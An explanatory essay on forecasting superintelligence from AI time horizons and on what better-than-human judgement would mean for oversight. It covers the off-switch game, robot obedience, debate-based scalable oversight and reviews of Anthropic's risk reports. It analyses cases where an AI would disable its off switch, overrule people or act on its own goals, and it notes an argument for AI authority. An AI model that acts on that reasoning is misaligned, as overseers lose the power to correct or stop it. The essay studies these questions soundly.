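The curve is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

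### From a work-month to a research field

By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the time to reach a longer horizon would be

$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold in hours}}{27}\right) \text{ months}$$

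Suppose three people agree on both figures but choose different thresholds for superintelligence. One chooses a month of one person's work, another chooses a year, and the third chooses ten years of work by 10,000 experts, which is near the low end of Google DeepMind's standard.

| Threshold | Hours of human work | Doublings from 27 hours | Time from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 | 2.6 | About 9 months |
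| One work-year | 2,000 | 6.2 | About 22 months |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million | 22.8 | Nearly 7 years |

The first person expects superintelligence in 2027, the second in 2028 and the third in 2033. They agree about how fast AI is progressing, but they could still argue about it because their dates differ.

The forecast date depends much more on how fast horizons double than on small changes to the largest threshold. Raising that threshold from 10,000 experts to 20,000 adds one doubling, or 3.6 months. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If doublings went back to taking seven months each, the work-month threshold would be a year and a half away and the 10,000-expert threshold more than 13 years away.

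Errors in the current horizon have a moderate effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift each date in the table by about four months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation ErnestScribbler tried, but he or she could not check whether stronger human testers on the harder tasks had biased the doubling times.

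### Why the example is no forecast

The calculation shows how much the threshold matters, but it can't predict when a machine will outperform a research field, because hours of human work can't just be added together. METR looks for tasks that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. It doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people or copies of a model could do them at the same time. A project for 10,000 experts includes much parallel work, as well as meetings and waiting for results, and nobody knows how long an indivisible task would need to be to match its difficulty.

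The table also extrapolates far beyond the data. METR's earlier set of about 230 tasks ran from one second to a little over 20 hours, a range of about 16 doublings, and the table's last row requires almost 23 more. Even near the top of that range, the estimates were rough. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the central estimate was about 12 hours, and Cotra quotes a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of how to fit the curve.

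Multiplying task length by the same factor may not add the same difficulty each time either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. A straight line on a chart of time horizons could accompany either accelerating or slowing progress in whatever people care about.

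The tasks are also mostly about software, and a 50% success rate is far below the reliability that Google DeepMind's standard requires. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

A threshold based on direction cannot be placed on the scale, because people choose the tasks before the timing starts. The time a decision takes is also a poor measure of its difficulty. A charity's director might choose a malaria research programme in an afternoon, which would make it a three-hour task. A model with a 27-hour horizon would seem easily capable of it, yet the choice could depend on decades of experience and take ten years to prove right or wrong.

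METR has begun to test work that requires more judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but forecasting a date for superhuman judgement would require a trend in that improvement, rather than the trend for software.

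### The slower case

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the charts behind the early dates give a misleading picture of real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmark results are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. He attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

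A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if horizons on real work grew as quickly as METR's, they would reach any threshold a year and a half later. Naam thinks the delay would be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Results vary widely by task, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models.

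Naam's ratios depend on converting a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons, and he discusses the objection that this index may not be the right measure. He also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and whether some of their tasks were impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% success overall.

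Naam argues persuasively that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a company can hand AI 27 hours of ordinary work. His evidence on growth is weaker because it covers only a few months at one company, and it can't show when AI will direct research on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The success rates of OpenAI's agents, like METR's, therefore mostly measure performance on work that people have chosen.

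Cotra's experience is a reason not to be confident in either direction. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6 in February, she thought her forecasts for software were much too low. Kinniment and colleagues' figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess, but METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

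### How soon superintelligence would follow AGI

Many forecasters expect superintelligence soon after AGI because AI can help to improve AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from one to the other, which could happen together:

- Companies could use more computing power and data to build larger models or run more copies.
- Researchers could invent fundamentally different methods.
- Many AGIs could work together and achieve more than any of them could alone.
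- AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI researchers.

They estimate that each year the same money buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each chip. Together, these give a roughly tenfold increase a year. If a company could run one copy of an AGI when it was first built, and its resources grew at that pace, it could run 10,000 copies four years later.

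Ten thousand copies of a median person would not amount to a research field, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how a group's abilities emerge from those of its members. But AI systems can share what they learn much faster than people can, and the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of AGIs running at very high speed would be a superintelligence, but they are less sure that companies could keep adding computing power for long enough.

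Several things could slow progress. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, though models might learn from data they generate themselves. More advanced systems might need so much computing power that companies could run only a few. Research also tends to get harder as people make the easier discoveries, so AI could do much more research each year without speeding up progress.

A small change in the balance between these forces makes a large difference to the forecast dates for distant thresholds. The next table uses the same three thresholds and the same initial doubling time of 3.6 months. Its last two columns show the results if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more.

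| Threshold | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% faster | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| One work-year | 22 months | 17 months | 29 months |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 6.9 years | 2.7 years | 23 years |

The dates for the work-month barely differ between columns, so progress before a system reached it would be poor evidence of which column was right. The wait between the work-month and the 10,000 experts would be about two years if doublings kept getting faster, and more than 22 years if they kept getting slower. Genewein and colleagues see no precedent to fit a model to, so they similarly conclude that recursive improvement could lead to explosive growth, fade quickly or fall somewhere in between.

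The interval between AGI and superintelligence depends on how people define both. If AGI means median human ability, and superintelligence means beating the best individual at virtually all tasks, the interval lasts until even the slowest abilities to develop have improved from the first level to the second. Progress in coding would not shorten it much if the slowest ability were social judgement. Keep the Future Human defines full AGI as performing at top expert level at essentially every task. A system that met this definition would need to improve only slightly to reach the same superintelligence, which could therefore follow almost at once.

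Lifland and colleagues' forecasts allow for a short interval if superintelligence is defined as outperforming humans. They think an AI that dominates AI research is likely in 2027, and they see a substantial chance that one that dominates nearly everything will arrive the same year. They also cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can keep driving further improvements. Under Google DeepMind's much higher standard, the interval would be short only if this feedback continued through many more rounds of improvement.

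Under the human-obsolescence definition, there is less reason to expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI, because AGI would also make human experts more capable. Some kinds of judgement also improve only as fast as real-world results arrive, so AI might make human judgement redundant in machine learning years before it did so in public health.

Under a control-based definition, superintelligence might not follow AGI. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system able to overcome a government could arrive before any machine matched a typical person across most tasks. A well-defended country could also have AGI for many years without ever facing a system able to defeat it.

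## What better-than-human judgement would mean for oversight

Oversight means people checking, correcting, approving or stopping what an AI system does. It usually relies on people being able to recognise bad decisions. If a system by definition has better judgement than its overseers, their corrections should make its decisions worse on average, because they will overrule more good decisions than bad ones.

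Suppose a system gets 90% of its yes-or-no decisions right, its overseer gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of all decisions, with the system right on 27% and the overseer right on 7%. If the overseer overrules the system every time they disagree, about four in five of her corrections will be mistakes.

She might still be worth having, because the 7% could include the few decisions that matter most, and she may know which of her own opinions are reliable. Whether a system should let people overrule it therefore depends on how sure it is, how often they are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Two papers by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, treat this as a mathematical problem.

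### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot designed to do what is best for a person, although it isn't certain what that is. The person can press the robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, without asking. The action has some value to the person, which may be negative.
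- It can stop, by switching itself off. This is worth 0.
- It can let the person decide, by announcing the action and waiting. If she allows the action, the result is worth whatever the action is worth. If she presses the switch, it is worth 0.

A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If the robot is unsure of its goal, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a person's decision whether to turn it off gives it information about the goal. If that person always decides correctly, she stops the bad actions and allows the good ones, so waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is.

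Real people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The robot's confidence that it is good is $p$, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. The three options are then worth

$$V(\text{act}) = 10p - 20(1-p)$$

$$V(\text{stop}) = 0$$

$$V(\text{defer}) = 10p(1-e) - 20(1-p)e$$

First suppose the robot is 60% confident and the person errs 30% of the time. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2. If the robot defers, the person allows a good action 70% of the time, which adds 4.2, and lets a bad one through 30% of the time, which subtracts 2.4. Deferring is worth 1.8, so it is the best option even though the person is often wrong.

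At 95% confidence, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to the same person is worth only 6.35. Most of the actions she stops are now good ones. Acting is the best option if she errs more than about 9.5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Act | Stop | Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time | Deferring is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 33% |
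| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 6.35 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 6.87 | 2% |

The last column shows the difficulty for superintelligence, because the more a system knows about what people want, the closer to perfect their decisions must be before it has a reason to wait for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

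A fixed error rate is a little unfair to people, who tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the chance that a person allows an action worth $U$ equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where this $e$ is the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. If $\beta$ is 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but lets the bad one through only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.4 at 60% confidence, nearly twice as much as before. At 95% it is worth 6.8, which is still less than acting.

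They also derive a general result, for a robot whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

- $\Delta$ is how much better deferring is than the better of the other two options.
- $\mu$ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that estimate, which measures how unsure the robot is.
- $\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its true value.
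- $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess.

The first term is the benefit of listening to someone whose decisions are informative. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if she made them at random. When a robot knows almost exactly what people want, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero, so there is almost no benefit to offset the loss from her mistakes.

Designers could deliberately keep a robot uncertain, but a robot that is too uncertain will always ask a human, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that it would be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. They therefore expect that as machines' decisions become more complex, it will become harder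 to give them a reason to accept oversight.

### When a robot should obey

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) covers a series of orders, and compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does whatever seems best for her.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a person sometimes gives poor orders, the best possible robot that infers what she wants from her orders gets better results than one that always obeys. To do so, it must sometimes disobey, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best available choice. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, but it takes longer to reach that gain because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

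The proof assumes that the robot's list of things the person might care about is complete. In simulations, robots with incomplete lists disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Suppose a hospital's system considers waiting times and money but not nurses' evenings at home. When the manager refuses to run operations in the evening, the system can explain her order only as a mistake, so it overrules her. Adding irrelevant items to the list was much less harmful in the simulations. Those robots obeyed more than they needed to, but they still did better than a robot that obeyed every order.

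Milli and colleagues found a way for a robot to detect that its list is incomplete. Nearly any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot that picks the preferences that best explain an order should almost always agree with the first order it receives. If it often disagrees, something is probably missing from its list, and it should obey. In a simulation with a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots with incomplete lists and did not worsen the results of the others.

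They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also think that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but they add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators shouldn't always accept a refusal.

### What overseers don't know

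In both models, the machine's goal is to do what is good for the person. The off-switch calculations also treat its confidence as accurate. Overseers of a real system don't know in advance whether either is true, and much of the purpose of oversight is to find out.

Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and not acting 0. A system is 95% confident about a group of actions, but only 60% of them are good. It calculates that acting is worth 8.5 on average, when the true value is −2. Deferring to a person who errs 30% of the time would be worth 1.8. The system's overconfidence would do no harm if more than about 82% of the actions were good, because acting would then be better than deferring to this person. But to find the true percentage, someone who can tell good decisions from bad has to check past ones.

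Accurate confidence doesn't give a system a reason to defer to people if its goal differs from theirs. Suppose an action is worth +10 by the system's own goal and −20 to people. A person who errs 30% of the time would allow the action 30% of the time, so deferring is worth 3 to the system and acting is worth 10. Understanding human values better wouldn't change this, because a system can understand them without acting on them.

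Overseers can work out whether to insist on deciding even if they can't tell which kind of system they have. If the system shares their goals and is 95% confident, insisting lowers the average result by 2.15 per decision. If it has the other goal, insisting raises the average result by 14, from −20 to −6. They should therefore insist if they think the chance that it has the other goal is above about 13%. If its bad actions would result in −2,000 instead of −20, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

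People can have good reason to overrule a system that is probably wiser than they are. Most of their corrections would be mistakes, but they would accept those mistakes in exchange for protection against a disaster. This protection depends on the system complying when they say no.

Overseers may also know something the system doesn't. Even a system that knew exactly what people wanted could make a disastrous choice if it lacked one important fact, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. But the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision about the off switch. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence could learn a great deal about people from what they have written, so it would depend much less on what they did with the switch.

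### How weaker judges could supervise stronger systems

Researchers call methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves "scalable oversight". In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides between them. This should work if a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In AI-assisted review, one model criticises another's answer, and the judge reads the criticism before accepting or rejecting the answer. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on answers labelled by a weaker one, hoping it will learn what the labels were meant to capture without copying their mistakes.

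Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as "mirror life". Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions.

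| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for supervising anything important when guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started well below the adviser's group, so it had more room to improve. The participants' confidence was more useful. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct, although these were only 28% of all judgements. An overseer could accept those and investigate the rest.

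The adviser was at a disadvantage because the researchers told it which statement to defend, and in half of the sessions that statement was false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this disadvantage by letting each model argue for the answer it had produced. Weaker AI models judged stronger ones on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

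Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. This is still a hypothesis, though a promising one, because it rests on only five pairings. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single independent criticism may be almost as useful as a full debate and would take less work.

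If the same condition applies to human judges, people could supervise a superintelligence this way only with help from another AI that is better than they are at spotting the superintelligence's mistakes. They would then have to decide whether to trust that second AI. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that using smaller models as judges is risky too. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%.

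The best method may also depend on how far behind the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes AI advisers who work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. Compared with debate, this method improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of two stronger judges. A wider gap also makes oversight harder. In a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, every method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

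The experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues used only questions with correct answers, against which the researchers scored the judges. These methods can help people check judgement about means, but they help much less with judgement about ends, such as the city's choice between parks and roads.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Independent evaluators don't yet base their case for safety mainly on oversight. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers hadn't intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or its training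 in good behaviour.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but changed none of its conclusions.

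Anthropic's argument also depends partly on its models having limited ability. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Bad judgement makes a model less useful, but it also limits the damage the model could do on its own. This protection weakens as models improve. In June METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had seen much more of Anthropic's data, agreed that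 the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A superintelligence with better judgement than people would have few of these limitations. Its developers would need some other reason to trust it, such as evidence about its goals or safeguards that worked against a very capable system.

### The case for handing over questions of ends

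Some philosophers and researchers think that people should eventually let a superintelligence work out which goals are worth pursuing. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. The system's makers describe a process for finding the right values and leave the system to carry it out, rather than giving it a list of values. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at reasoning about values, so its conclusions would be more likely to be correct.

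The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. The system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with someone who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. She wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A, but in a sense she wants box B, because the diamond is there.

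The main argument for this approach is that people have often been badly wrong about which goals to pursue. For centuries many thoughtful people defended slavery. If they had built a superintelligence and told it to preserve their values for ever, the result would have been terrible. We probably have moral blind spots too, and a system that always deferred to our present opinions could help preserve them.

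Supporters can also say that the system's goals would still come from people. Rather than impose its own tastes, the system would try to work out what people would conclude after more thought, much as a good financial adviser considers what a client will want at 70.

The proposal is more convincing for the boxes than for a city budget. The woman already wants the diamond, so she is only mistaken about means, and she can open box B to check. For the budget, a system might predict what residents would think about parks and roads after a year of study. They may come to favour parks if they spend the year reading about air pollution, or roads if they spend it driving ambulances. Somebody has to decide what counts as knowing more, and that decision is partly a judgement about ends.

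Somebody also has to decide whose wishes count. Bostrom discussed whether to include children, future people and animals, and different answers could lead to very different goals. A superintelligence could help its makers think about this, but they would have to make the first choice themselves, because the process for working out those wishes isn't defined until they choose whose to include.

Yudkowsky considered a safeguard in which one person, a "last judge", could look at the outcome in advance and veto it. This safeguard raises the off-switch problem again. A judge who approves only outcomes that seem right to her may block the moral progress that the proposal is meant to allow. But if she also approves outcomes that seem wrong to her, on the grounds that the system is wiser, her veto gives no protection.

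### The case for keeping human direction

One reason for people to keep choosing the ends is that they can't verify a system's judgement about which ends to choose. If a system had better judgement than people, some of its recommendations would look wrong to them, but so would those of a system that had made a serious mistake. People can reduce the risk by trying a recommendation on a small scale and for a limited time, provided they can still reverse it. Some choices, such as letting a species die out, can't be tried this way.

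A second reason would apply even if everyone knew the system was right. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "she knows better" to "she should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. People have to live with a government's decisions whether or not they agree, so on this view it owes them a say, or at least reasons they could accept. Residents who lose a vote on the city budget had as much say as anyone else and can campaign to change the result next year. If a machine with final authority set the budget, residents who disagreed could only be told they were mistaken.

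The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that democracy is justified by its results, and that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. If he is right, an AI system with a long record of making better decisions than humans would have a strong claim to make those decisions.

Voters could also choose to give a system authority, as parliaments let central banks set interest rates. That would answer most of the complaint about legitimacy if the voters could take the authority back. But a central bank usually works towards an aim that politicians have set, such as low inflation, so the comparison supports letting a system decide how to pursue an aim, but not which aims to pursue.

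A third reason is that people may have a right to decide their own aims even when someone else would choose better ones. In many countries a competent adult can refuse an operation even if every doctor thinks she should have it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, but he made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. His argument seems to support the authority of a superintelligence only outside those matters.

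The argument for human direction is strongest when the person who decides also bears the consequences. A woman who refuses an operation mainly risks her own life. But if, to keep control, a government rejects a system's better plan for fighting malaria, children who had no say may die. Anyone who defends human direction "even at a cost" has to explain why those children should bear the harm.

One compromise is for people to choose the ends and the system to choose the means. This fits most of the arguments on both sides, but it is hard to apply because a plan contains many small decisions about ends. A system told only to shorten hospital waiting lists might put easy cases ahead of urgent ones. Its overseers would have to notice such choices, or the system would have to report them. The overseers' ability to check that it had reported the important ones might matter more than their ability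 to match its medical judgement.

### When oversight would have to change

Under the outperformance definition, a system is superintelligent once it is better than people at virtually everything. People would become less reliable at checking and correcting its work in each field as it overtook them there, so overseers would need proof checkers, independent critics or other tools long before it reached that threshold. Human corrections could still be useful after that, since people might catch mistakes that the system missed.

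The human-obsolescence definition gives a clearer signal for when to relax one kind of oversight, the routine correction of a system's work. When adding people no longer improves the results in a field, their corrections achieve nothing, and people can concentrate on setting goals, auditing the system and keeping the power to stop it. But they can trust the signal only if they can measure the results without relying on the system's own account of them. The signal may also come too late to be useful for deciding when to tighten security.

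Under control-based definitions, oversight has to change before superintelligence exists. Once a system can defeat the people who are supposed to govern it, they can switch it off or impose new rules only if it doesn't resist. This is why the British and American bills would also restrict systems that fall short of superintelligence. Under these definitions, developers can use evidence of a model's limits to estimate how much time they may have left to build better safeguards.

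People's help might stop improving a system's work before or after they lose control of the system. If it happened while they could still switch the system off, they could hand over decisions gradually and take them back if something went wrong. If they lost control first, they could no longer correct the system's mistakes, even though it would still need their help.
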